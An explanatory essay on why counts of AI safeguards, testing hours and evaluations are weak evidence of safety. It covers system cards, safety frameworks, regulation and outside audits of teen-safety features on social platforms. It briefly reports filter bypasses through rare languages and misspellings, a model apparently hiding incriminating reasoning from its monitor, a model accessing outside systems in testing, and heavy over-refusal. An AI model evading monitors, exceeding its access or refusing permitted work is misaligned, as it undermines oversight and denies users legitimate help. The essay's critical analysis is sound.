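# When counts of safeguards stand in for evidence that an AI system is safe

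## What is a safeguard count, and what must be true for it to show safety?

A safeguard count is a number of protective measures, hours of testing or completed evaluations offered as evidence that an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe. A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm from such a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seventeen technical kinds, including removing dangerous material from a model's training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests, and screening what users type and what the model answers. Company rules and procedures are safeguards too. Developers report counts of all these in system cards, the documents they publish with a model to describe its testing and safeguards. Regulators and rating bodies also use such counts.

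Suppose a developer releases a chatbot and calls it safe because it has 12 policies, 5 filters, 4,000 hours of red-teaming and 60 evaluations. Claims of this form are common. A policy here is a written rule, such as a ban on using the chatbot to write malicious software. A filter is a separate program that reads each request or answer and blocks the ones it classifies as harmful. In red-teaming, testers try to make a system fail or to defeat its safeguards. An evaluation is a test with set tasks and a scoring rule, and an evaluation suite is a collection of evaluations run on one model and reported together.

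The policies and filters are things the developer has, the 4,000 hours are effort spent, and the 60 evaluations are tests run. It helps to distinguish these because each can fail to show safety in a different way. A policy can go unread. Testers can spend their hours on attacks that nobody would try. The number of evaluations would still be 60 if the model had failed every one.

### Structure, process and outcome

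Medicine has faced this problem for longer. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (Donabedian, 2005; first published in 1966) describes three things an assessor can examine. Structure is the setting of care, including facilities, equipment, staff qualifications, administration and finance. Process is the care itself, for example whether the doctor took a complete history, ordered suitable tests and operated competently. Outcome is whether the patient recovered, regained function and survived.

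The invented developer's 12 policies and 5 filters are structure. A later review of hospital medicine, *Do hospitalist physicians improve the quality of inpatient care delivery?*, classes organisational policies as structure, along with staffing and training. The filters count as structure because they are equipment. The red-teaming hours and the 60 evaluations are process. The evaluations fit less neatly because each one also produced a score, which may be evidence about outcomes, but the count of 60 doesn't include the scores.

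Even calling these two figures "process" measures overstates what they show. Donabedian wanted assessors to judge whether care was appropriate, complete and competent. Reporting 4,000 hours of red-teaming is like reporting how many hours a hospital's surgeons spent operating, which doesn't show how well they operated.

Work on AI auditing has a similar division. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) follows the researcher Mökander in distinguishing audits of a company's governance and quality management from audits of the AI system's own properties. Its proposed method covers both.

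People who assess structure assume that good care follows from the right settings and equipment, a relationship that Donabedian thought was "often not well established". He pictured care as a chain of events, each the goal of the one before it and a condition for the one after, and he held that every link needs its own validation. The more links an inference skips, the weaker it gets. A count such as "five filters" describes only the first event in a chain that runs roughly like this: the company has the filter, the filter reads a request, the filter blocks the request, and the person who meant harm fails to cause it.

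Measured behaviour is what the system did under stated conditions, reported as a rate or an amount of effort, with its denominator. One example is the rate of blocked requests. This rate is one step removed from harm, because a blocked user may find the same instructions elsewhere and a user who gets an answer may do nothing with it, but it is still much more closely tied to harm than the number of filters is.

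### Six premises between the count and the claim

Concluding that an AI system is safe because it has five filters requires accepting six premises, any of which can be false even if the system does have five filters.

1. Each filter exists. The developer's website lists five, but engineers are still building one of them for the next release.
2. Each filter is switched on. All five run in the chatbot's app, and a business that reaches the same model through a programming interface gets none. Real products do differ in this way. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two share identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), and vetted users of Mythos get looser safeguards in areas such as biology.
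3. Each filter works. One filter catches a request for bomb-making instructions in English and lets the same request through in Swahili. Bengio and colleagues list the use of less common languages among known ways round safeguards, though many current models resist it. The share of harmful cases that a safeguard fails to stop is its miss rate.
4. Each filter addresses a real threat. One of the five blocks swearing. The developer's threat model, its statement of who could cause which harm and by what route, concerns novices who want help with malicious software. The filter does its job perfectly and has no effect on them.
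5. Each filter adds something the others lack. Filters that a harmful request must pass in turn are layers, and the share that gets past every layer is the joint miss rate. If two filters each miss 10 requests in 100, the joint miss rate is 10% when they miss the same ten. It is zero when they miss different ones.
6. Each filter stays in place. Users complain about blocked homework questions, so an engineer makes one filter less sensitive. There were five filters before the change and there are five after it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) for this reason asks for evidence that controls, policies and monitoring remain effective over time, on top of evidence from tests.

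The same premises apply to the other numbers with small changes. A policy is "switched on" if somebody enforces it. Red-teaming hours give some evidence of safety if the testers attacked the version the developer later released, had the skill to break it, and found problems in the last thousand hours that they had not found earlier, and if the developer fixed those problems and the earlier ones. An evaluation from March may no longer describe a model that the developer retrained in June.

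Developers tend to give evidence for the early premises and much less for the later ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities the companies test for and what they will do if they find them. For measures against loss of control, no company showed that its assurance processes met the thresholds it was supposed to meet. The measures may still work, but readers can't tell from the frameworks whether they do.

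Even when all six premises hold, they establish only that the safeguards reduce harm, while "safe" is a claim about how much harm remains. Five good filters may be plenty for a model that can do little damage but far too few for one that can help build a weapon. To argue properly that a system is safe, a developer needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting.

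### What makes a number a measurement of behaviour

Unlike "five filters," the statement "the system stopped 97 of 100 harmful requests and wrongly refused 2 of 100 harmless ones" has a defined event and a denominator. It gives a miss rate of 3% and a false refusal rate of 2%, where a false refusal is the blocking of a harmless request or action. It still lacks the test conditions and a comparison, which a measurement also needs. A fuller version would add that all five filters were on, that each tester had one attempt per request, and that last year's system stopped 90.

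The false refusals matter because a filter that blocks everything stops every harmful request. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one test of long practical work, after flagging science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Even small error rates can produce many errors when there are many requests. If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, the invented system lets 30 harmful requests through and turns away about 20,000 harmless ones.

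Defining the event to be counted takes care. When Fable 5 declined a question, an older model answered in its place. The testing firm Artificial Analysis included those substitute answers in its score. Vals AI, another testing firm, published two scores for the same model, one that included the substitute answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. Whoever labels the events can also be wrong. Donabedian cites a hospital whose pathologist reported a certain abnormality in 60 to 65% of tissue samples, but a re-examination put the true figure between 5 and 8%.

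OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes both a count of effort and an estimated rate with a stated event, denominator and conditions. For the first, OpenAI reports that it used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-chip time to search automatically for universal bypasses, which are single methods that defeat a system's safeguards across most of a set of forbidden requests. For the second, it estimates that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with its flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would violate its harassment policy. To get this figure, OpenAI took past conversations between users and the previous model, GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the final reply, and labelled the results automatically.

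For comparison, OpenAI ran the same simulation for GPT-5.5 and found about the same overall rate of violations. Forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and bad mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Either change could be due to chance, because OpenAI used a loose statistical threshold and did not correct for testing many categories at once. About one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed. Readers can see this problem and allow for it, but they can't do the same with the figure of 700,000 hours.

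A comparison without a denominator is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI also writes that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. Better detection would produce that result, but so would a filter that blocks many more harmless requests. OpenAI warns that the new measures can get in the way of ordinary users.

The meaning of an error rate depends on how the test was run. OpenAI ran its tests of forbidden content on the model without the surrounding filters and deliberately chose difficult prompts, so the error rates don't describe the finished product or ordinary traffic. Anthropic notes in its card which configuration each test used. A small sample also leaves the true rate uncertain. With 3 misses in 100 requests, the usual 95% interval for the true miss rate runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, which is too wide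 to distinguish a good filter from a mediocre one.

Sometimes the recorded event is only a sign of what people care about. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for a later model, GPT-6 Astra, reports a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. It also reports that Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there. If the monitor relies on that reasoning, some of the drop could reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade, and its other tests also found Astra better behaved, so the improvement is probably real, though its size is less certain.

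Better statistics will not remove some limits of behavioural tests. *Position* (2026), a paper on what such tests can establish, accepts that they are often adequate for narrow properties such as demographic bias or a specific capability. But it argues that they cannot show the absence of hidden objectives, because they record what a model did, not what it would do in untested circumstances. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its examples concern claims about ability, but the questions apply equally to a miss rate. A count such as "five filters" fails on the second question, because counting filters does not involve testing them.

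### Why people use counts anyway

Safeguard counts are easy to collect. An outsider can count the policies on a developer's website in an afternoon, without access to the model and without writing harmful requests. Counts are often public, and a regulator can use them to compare ten companies in one table. An honest count also takes a developer some effort to produce. At about 2,000 working hours a year, 4,000 hours of red-teaming is two people's work for a year, and a company that cared nothing for safety would probably not pay for it.

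Outcomes are hard to measure, and critics of counts sometimes understate this. Donabedian called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of care but also listed their limitations: other causes affect them, some take decades to appear, and a bad result does not show where the fault lies. The same problems apply to AI, and they are worse for rare disasters, where waiting for the outcome would defeat the purpose of assessing safety. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) attributes some of the uncertainty about how well safeguards work to the lack of common metrics and evaluation methods.

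A low count can be more informative than a high one. If a developer of a powerful public chatbot has no filters and has done no red-teaming, that is a good reason to worry, with few further assumptions needed. A reader learns much less from an increase from five filters to ten. If people are rewarded for raising a count, it may also lose its value as evidence, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

Donabedian allowed that several well-chosen indices might work like borings in a geological survey, where a few samples let the surveyor reconstruct the whole, but only if the ground between the borings is continuous. For a hospital, that means good performance in one part of its work has to go with good performance in the rest, and only measurement can show whether it does.

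## Do published policies and safety reports show that a system is safe?

Outsiders can rarely take measurements inside an AI company, so most start with the documents it publishes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a typical safety framework, covers three areas of dangerous capability and sets the levels in each that call for stronger safeguards. A system card applies the framework to a particular model. In its card for the August 2026 update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI treats both new models as having "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry. Some companies also publish governance documents for regulators. OpenAI (2026) released one in May to explain how its practices match Californian and European rules.

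A framework consists mostly of promises, while a system card usually includes results from tests of how the system behaves. Readers still have to check which product the results apply to. OpenAI's August card distinguishes the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol because some OpenAI products still run the July version.

### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". They can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which dates from July 2025. Developers that sign the Code must give the EU's AI Office two kinds of document, a safety framework and a report on each model. They must also have processes for assessing risks, testing their models and reporting serious incidents. Some measurement is compulsory too, because Article 55 of the Act requires evaluation under "standardised protocols",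 as *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) points out. But neither the Act nor the Code sets a miss rate that safeguards must achieve. Developers define their own levels of acceptable risk and have to justify them.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and publish a report summarising their risk assessments with each new frontier model. A company that breaks its framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The law sets no minimum for the test results, so a company with a weak framework can still comply fully.

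A company that adopts ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets policies for AI, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company may leave some out if it explains why. An outside auditor can then certify the company. The certificate shows that the company runs a management system, but it doesn't show what share of harmful requests the company's filters miss.

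Rules like these affect what companies write. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on harmful manipulation, which is not one of the three areas in the Preparedness Framework. It is harder to establish whether the rules affect how the models behave.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored governance, and two more reviewed all the scores. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% for exemplary treatment. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the twelve companies' best treatment of each criterion would have scored 54%.

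The researchers deliberately chose a demanding standard, and low marks are partly to be expected in a young field. But one criterion directly concerns whether safeguards work. To get full marks on it, a company must show in advance that its safeguards against misuse are sufficient, for example by presenting experiments in which a certain amount of training made a model resist 99.9% of attempts to bypass its refusals. Six companies scored 25%, three scored 10% and three scored zero. Those that scored 25% had generally described or promised some testing of their safeguards, without saying what result would be good enough.

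Another criterion was whether companies set numerical thresholds for these safeguards, such as requiring that fewer than 1% of bypass attempts succeed. Without a threshold, no test result counts as a failure. No company scored above 10% on this criterion.

SaferAI based its grades only on the frameworks, so a company would score badly if it had excellent safeguards but a short framework, and well if it made good promises but ignored them. The researchers also scored whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good. A company gets credit for promising outside audits even if it hires weak auditors, and the audits may be narrow. Anthropic's framework, for instance, limited its roughly annual outside review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". SaferAI had also helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

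Raters rank the same companies differently. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while the rating site AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch considers safety practices beyond the frameworks, and SaferAI gives more weight to firm wording. Neither score measures how safe Meta's models are.

### What the model reports leave out

System cards should be better evidence, since they contain test results. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined three of the most detailed system cards from spring 2025, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They checked how each company reported its tests of knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons against a standard called STREAM, whose criteria include the number of questions, the grading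 method and the scores of human experts. For most tests, two of the researchers judged the reporting separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They then invited the companies to object.

Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one card, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No card met the remaining seven. Coverage varied a lot between tests. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Google DeepMind never met more than 5 of 19. None of the three companies gave a sample question or said what evidence would have proved its conclusions wrong.

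Omissions like these can mislead a careful reader. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and about the same on the other three, although the humans took a harder version of the virology test.

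A company can also report its results fully without explaining why they mean the model is safe. This is the main complaint in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025). OpenAI had said that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but had not reached that point. Yet o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, and did so well on the fourth that OpenAI called it nearly saturated. These results look more like evidence of danger than of safety, and OpenAI did not say what score would have changed its mind. Anthropic mentioned thresholds for many of its tests but mostly did not explain what they meant. Google DeepMind gave no threshold for its cybersecurity tests, though Stein-Perlman accepts that the scores were low enough to suggest safety.

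One reader who replied to the essay defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require a model to remember things over a long project or to learn as it goes. A model might therefore beat experts at answering questions and still be of little use to someone building a weapon. This is plausible, but the company should make the argument in its system card, with evidence, so that readers can judge it.

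The two reviews largely cover the same reports, all from the first half of 2025, so they don't show how common these faults are today. The argument for releasing a model has also changed since then. A developer that treats its models as highly capable, as OpenAI does with GPT-5.6, now has to argue that its safeguards are good enough, rather than that the models lack dangerous abilities. SaferAI found the frameworks very weak on safeguards.

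In a more recent and more general account, Vishwarupe and colleagues divide safety claims into five types and describe what developers typically fail to disclose about each. The examples are illustrative, and the right-hand column is the researchers' own judgement of current practice.

| Type of claim | Example | What developers typically leave undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness test | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | The prompts, the instructions to raters and the reason for the threshold |
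| Improvement through training | Training reduces toxic answers by 80% | The program that scored answers during training, and the way the developer tested the result |
| Red-teaming summary | Outside testers found no help with weapons above the threshold | The testing protocol and the reason for the threshold |
| Resistance to bypasses | The model refuses 99% of bypass attempts | The attempts and the scoring rules |
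| Overall risk rating | The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | A clear method, and any access for independent testers |

They argue that disclosure gets worse as the stakes rise. Anyone can rerun a standard image-recognition experiment, but almost nobody can rerun the tests behind a claim that a model gives no dangerous help with weapons. Their example of relatively good practice is Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute published its own evaluation. But key sections of the risk assessment were redacted, and third parties could not reproduce the evidence for the main safety claims.

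Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a good set of questions about building weapons could help someone build one. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose confidential review for such material. Under their proposal, a developer that can't share the evidence even in confidence could mention the result but not use it to justify a release.

### How a disclosure score becomes a count

Scoring companies on what they disclose puts pressure on them to disclose more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly rating of this kind, gave developers an average of 40 out of 100 in 2025. But a disclosure score can itself become a safeguard count, because a developer that reveals a miss rate of 50% has disclosed as much as one that reveals a rate of 1%.

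In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) discuss how this danger applies to their own work. They built a public tool that gathers test results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, or standard tests that many developers use. The tool measures, among other things, completeness, which is the share of 28 documentation items available for a benchmark. The median is 10.7%. The documentation always includes the score but never a link to a plan registered before the test.

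The researchers warn that developers may present high completeness as evidence of a good evaluation, when it shows only that the documentation is adequate. They call this "safetywashing". In their data, MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, has 26 of the 28 items. Yet 98% of the results on it lack at least one setting that another tester would need to repeat them, and two organisations recorded scores of 20.9% and 61.8% for Meta's Llama 3.2.

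Completeness can also rise without any change to the testing. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those for which the tool had an automatically generated description scored 93% for completeness, and the rest scored 11%. The descriptions help readers, but generating one doesn't change the benchmark or GPT-5. Reuel and colleagues left out letter grades and pass marks to discourage misuse, but admit they can't fully prevent it.

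SaferAI's grades have a similar weakness. A company could score 54%, three times the median, by copying its competitors' best paragraphs without improving a single filter. SaferAI marks down vague wording, so the copied promises would be fairly firm, but their value would depend on whether the company kept them.

### Whether written policies change conduct

In an experiment published in 2018, McNamara and colleagues tested whether a written policy affects people's decisions. They gave 11 short descriptions of ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They told some participants to consider the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, and compared their decisions with those of a control group. The instruction had no observed effect on the decisions.

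This is good evidence that telling people to consider a code does not by itself change their decisions much. But with 168 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect, and it used imagined cases in which nobody enforced the code. A safety framework can name the person who must approve a release and set dates for tests, and in California a company can be fined for ignoring it. So the experiment is a reason not to assume that a policy works, but it can't show that an enforced framework fails.

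The evidence on frameworks themselves comes from individual cases and is mixed. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a system card. OpenAI's handling of Astra looks more like a policy having an effect. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that it had. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, which requires stronger safeguards.

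Between those dates OpenAI also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The framework may not have caused the pause. An unreleased OpenAI model had recently accessed outside systems during an internal test, and a company with no framework might also have paused after that.

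### When companies change their policies

A company can also remove a commitment it finds too burdensome. Until February 2026, Anthropic's framework committed the company to pausing training of more capable models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The framework already allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a competitor reached the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Version 3 removed the commitment to pause unilaterally.

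Anthropic explained the change at length, and Holden Karnofsky, who works there, publicly defended the new version. One argument for such flexibility is that rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk, because staff have a reason to conclude that a model has not crossed a threshold if crossing it would force the company to stop. As Vishwarupe and colleagues describe it, the April 2026 version also provides for public risk reports with few redactions and for outside reviewers to see fuller private versions. Still, anyone who had relied on the promise to pause could no longer do so. SaferAI graded the earlier version, so Anthropic's leading score of 34% is for a policy that is no longer in force.

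OpenAI announced its revision at an even more sensitive time. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after its first warning about Astra, it said that its framework, most of which it had written in December 2023, was outdated and that it was preparing a new version. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, links the decision to Astra nearing the Critical threshold.

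The new rules may well be stricter. eWeek reports that OpenAI was restricting network access for its research systems and adding monitoring that would use about 20% more computing power on the monitored work. If staff could not show within 30 minutes that an alert was false, OpenAI would stop the process. It also applied the existing threshold to Astra in September. But the company was rewriting its rules just as a model was reaching the highest level in them, and a company under commercial pressure could use the same opportunity to loosen its rules.

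The people who carry out a policy can also change. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Reading the framework could not settle the question, because its text would be the same in either case.

Smaller edits are easier to miss. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares successive versions from Google DeepMind and xAI. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI research moving much faster than it did from 2020 to 2024, for example twice as fast. The next version referred only to "historical rates". xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cybersecurity tests in July 2025. The final version, published in August, omitted the thresholds. The researchers accept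 that a company may revise a commitment because it has learned the original was poor. But these companies gave no clear reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether that had happened. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change.

### Why publication is still useful

Published policies let people outside a company check whether it has broken or changed its commitments, which is a good reply to much of this criticism. Outsiders could see that xAI had broken a commitment because xAI had published it. SaferAI could compare old and new wording because both were public. Six companies, including Mistral AI, promised at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish frameworks but had not done so when SaferAI graded the others. Outsiders cannot tell whether those six have since abandoned any internal safety rules.

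OpenAI's pause shows how a published promise can be useful even when nobody is sure whether the company kept it. Its framework committed it to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. Outsiders can cite that wording when they ask OpenAI whether pausing one large training run was enough. If OpenAI had promised nothing, it could have presented any pause as more than it had to do.

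This only works if the commitment is precise enough for someone to tell whether the company has broken it. Naver, a South Korean technology company, says it will evaluate its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold, and an outsider with access to its test dates could check whether it did. Nobody can check a promise that a company "may consider" pausing or will consult experts "as appropriate", and SaferAI found such wording in most frameworks. Fines may make the problem worse, because a company that can be punished for breaking its own framework has a reason to make it vaguer. The EU Code partly counteracts this by specifying what a framework must contain, while SB 53 gives companies more freedom to decide how much they promise.

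## Do advertised safeguards work when outsiders test them?

Anyone can open an Instagram account and try its safety features. Researchers have twice tested, one by one, the features that social media companies advertise for protecting children. Many of these features are ordinary settings, such as a switch that turns off comments, and only some use AI. But the companies cite the number of features much as AI developers cite the number of filters. Meta, which owns Instagram, told a UK parliamentary committee that its accounts for teenagers come with "over 50 built-in protections".

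### The 2025 audit of Instagram

In September 2024 Meta introduced Teen Accounts, which automatically give teenagers stricter settings for privacy, messages and content. A year later, campaigners and researchers published test results for those settings and Instagram's older safety tools in Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*. Arturo Béjar, a former safety director at Facebook who became a whistleblower, ran the first tests in March 2025. Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University, worked with him on a second round in June and July.

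The testers started from a list of 53 safety tools on Meta's website. They dropped four that had little to do with safety and two they could test only by uploading harmful material, which left 47. The list consisted of announcements, some about features that no longer existed. One of the 47 items announced that Teen Accounts were coming to the European Union. Two others, from 2021 and 2024, announced limits on adults messaging teenagers they don't know, and the same flaw appears in the results for both.

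The researchers set up teen accounts with the default settings and used them both as an ordinary teenager would and as one trying to get round the restrictions. They linked parent accounts to supervise the teen accounts, and created other adult and teen accounts to play strangers or bullies. They tested the teen accounts immediately and again after two weeks, and kept screen recordings and screenshots as evidence.

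A feature got a red rating if it had disappeared, or if a user could get round it by accident or with less than three minutes of effort. It got yellow if it worked but had an important limitation, such as users having to find it and switch it on. It got green only if it worked, prevented harm instead of just reducing it, benefited the wider community and was on by default.

| Type of feature | Tested | Green | Yellow | Red |
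|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted contact and bullying | 24 | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Sensitive content | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Time spent on the app | 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Age checks, Teen Accounts and parental controls | 8 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 47 | 8 | 9 | 30 |

Fairplay describes the green features, 17% of the total, as the ones that worked as advertised. But a feature had to do more than that to be rated green, and the detailed results describe ten features (21%) as working as described. Fairplay also seems to have applied its standard loosely. Green features must be on by default, but an activity dashboard that users have to switch on evidently got green. The explanation of the 30 red ratings also accounts for only 29. These inconsistencies don't change the overall picture much, but they make the 17% figure less precise than it looks.

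The percentages also give every feature the same weight. The option to pin a friendly comment, which worked, counts as much as the limits on messages from adult strangers. Béjar compared Instagram to a car with about 50 airbags in which the ones around the driver don't inflate.

Laura Edelson, a Northeastern computer scientist who co-directs Cybersecurity for Democracy, oversaw a review of the findings, according to Reuters' *Teens still at risk on Instagram despite safety features* (2025). Reuters confirmed some of the findings through its own tests and internal Meta documents, in which safety staff warned that Meta had failed to maintain its systems for automatically detecting content about eating disorders and self-harm.

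This outside support is valuable because some of the people behind the audit had a political aim. Béjar told Hendrix (2025), in *Evaluating Instagram's Promises to Protect Teens*, that he thought only some form of regulation would improve things, and the audit's report calls on the US Congress to pass a child-safety law. Cybersecurity for Democracy did not help write the sections that call for legislation.

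### The 2026 audit of four platforms

Edelson then led a wider audit at the Cybersafety Research Center, a joint initiative of the same two universities. The researchers tested 86 features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. According to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?*, the tests ran from December 2025 to June 2026 with support from the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for stronger child protection online.

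The Star's *Many child safety features on social apps don’t work, report finds* (2026) describes how researchers reviewed hundreds of company statements to see what the companies had promised. The wording often implied more protection than the platforms gave. One researcher complained that companies used phrases like "We make it difficult" without describing the measures behind them. The team left out parental controls and tested only features that apply directly to young users or that those users can switch on themselves.

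The researchers again created teen and adult accounts. They tried each feature as a child using the app normally, as a teenager trying to get round the feature, or as an adult trying to reach a child. According to the team's summary, the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*, they checked whether each feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it. A feature had to meet both conditions to pass. Thirty-five passed and 51 failed.

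Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* reports that, of the features that failed, nine were missing, meaning that the researchers could not trigger them even by following the company's description. Another 34 were broken, and 12 of those were also hard to find. The remaining eight were only hard to find.

The headline figure of more than half of the features not working as advertised includes those last eight, which apparently did work for anyone who found them. If those eight count as working, exactly half of the features failed, 43 of 86. The researchers had good reason to count them as failures, since a setting that no child finds is of little use. Still, a company could fix those eight by moving them to a better place in the menus, while the other 43 need repair.

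Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* reports failure rates of 73% on Snapchat, 66% on Instagram, 55% on YouTube and 50% on TikTok. That means 3 of Snapchat's 11 features passed, 10 of Instagram's 29, 10 of YouTube's 22 and 12 of TikTok's 24. The number of features was some guide to how many worked, since Snapchat had the fewest of both, but Instagram had seven more features than YouTube and the same number that worked.

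The 2025 and 2026 audits covered different features and used different standards, so the rise in Instagram's pass rate from 17% to 34% is not good evidence of improvement.

The *New York Times*, whose article The Star republished, replicated many of the findings. Nearly a month after the researchers had told Snapchat about the problem, Times reporters confirmed that adult accounts could still find teenagers by username and send them friend requests.

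### How one feature failed and another passed

Instagram promises to block searches for material about self-harm and eating disorders and to offer links to help instead. Both worked when the 2025 team submitted certain phrases in full. When they typed only part of a phrase, Instagram suggested accounts that promoted self-harm. Misspelling a word or searching in Spanish also got past the block. After a test account opened such material, Instagram began recommending more of it elsewhere in the app.

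Fairplay thinks the feature relies on a narrow list of banned terms. Meta's own AI assistant did better in some of the tests, recognizing that a misspelled search was about self-harm while the results on the same screen still recommended harmful accounts. If Meta had tested only the exact phrases on its list, it would have found no misses.

In 2026, misspellings still got past the restrictions on Instagram, TikTok and Snapchat. YouTube's search restrictions passed the researchers' test, which suggests that the problem is not too hard to solve.

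One feature that passed was TikTok's treatment of children under 13. A child who signs up with their real birthdate gets a version of the app that only plays videos, without search or messaging, and can't sign up again on the same device with an earlier birthdate. This works partly because TikTok removed the risky functions, so it doesn't have to detect each bad search or message, and because it anticipated that the obvious workaround would be to try again with a different date. The feature doesn't protect a child who gives a false date the first time.

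### What the companies said in reply

Meta called the 2025 report "misleading, dangerously speculative", according to the Associated Press' *Instagram’s ‘Deliberate Design Choices’ Make It Unsafe for Teens Despite Meta Promises*. The company complained that the researchers had rated many tools on what they wanted the tools to do rather than on what Meta had promised. For example, Fairplay accepted that users could hide comments manually, as described, but objected that this puts the burden on the victim and that users can't give a reason for hiding a comment, which Meta had never said they could do.

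This is a fair criticism of the rating system, which marks down a feature for being optional even if Meta advertised it as optional, but it mostly affects the yellow ratings. If all nine yellow features counted as working, the share of working features would rise to 36%, and 30 features would still be red. A few of the red ratings are also debatable. One went to a setting that once let users hide the like and view counts on their posts, which Meta had quietly changed to hide only likes.

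Meta also said that the researchers had misunderstood Hidden Words, a tool that filters offensive language. They had sent abusive messages from one teen account to another and seen no filtering, but Meta said the tool covers only message requests. Fairplay's own table describes the tool the same way, so Meta may well be right about that test. But Meta's explanation does not cover Instagram's separate warnings about hurtful comments. The researchers posted the insult that Meta had used as an example when it announced those warnings, and no warning appeared.

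A similar dispute arose in 2026 over a prompt that asks users to rethink a hurtful comment. The researchers said it was missing, and Instagram said it does not appear when the two users follow each other. If Instagram is right, the prompt works as designed, but a teenager won't see it when being cruel to a classmate if they follow each other, and parents would probably want to know that.

Meta's best argument is that teenagers in Teen Accounts have seen less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Its head of safety, Antigone Davis, told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that the company's own research shows this. These outcomes are the right things to measure, and the claim could be true even if most of the features failed the audit, because a few good defaults might produce most of the improvement. But Meta's replies to the audits gave no figures,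 so readers can't tell how large a reduction it is claiming or what it compared.

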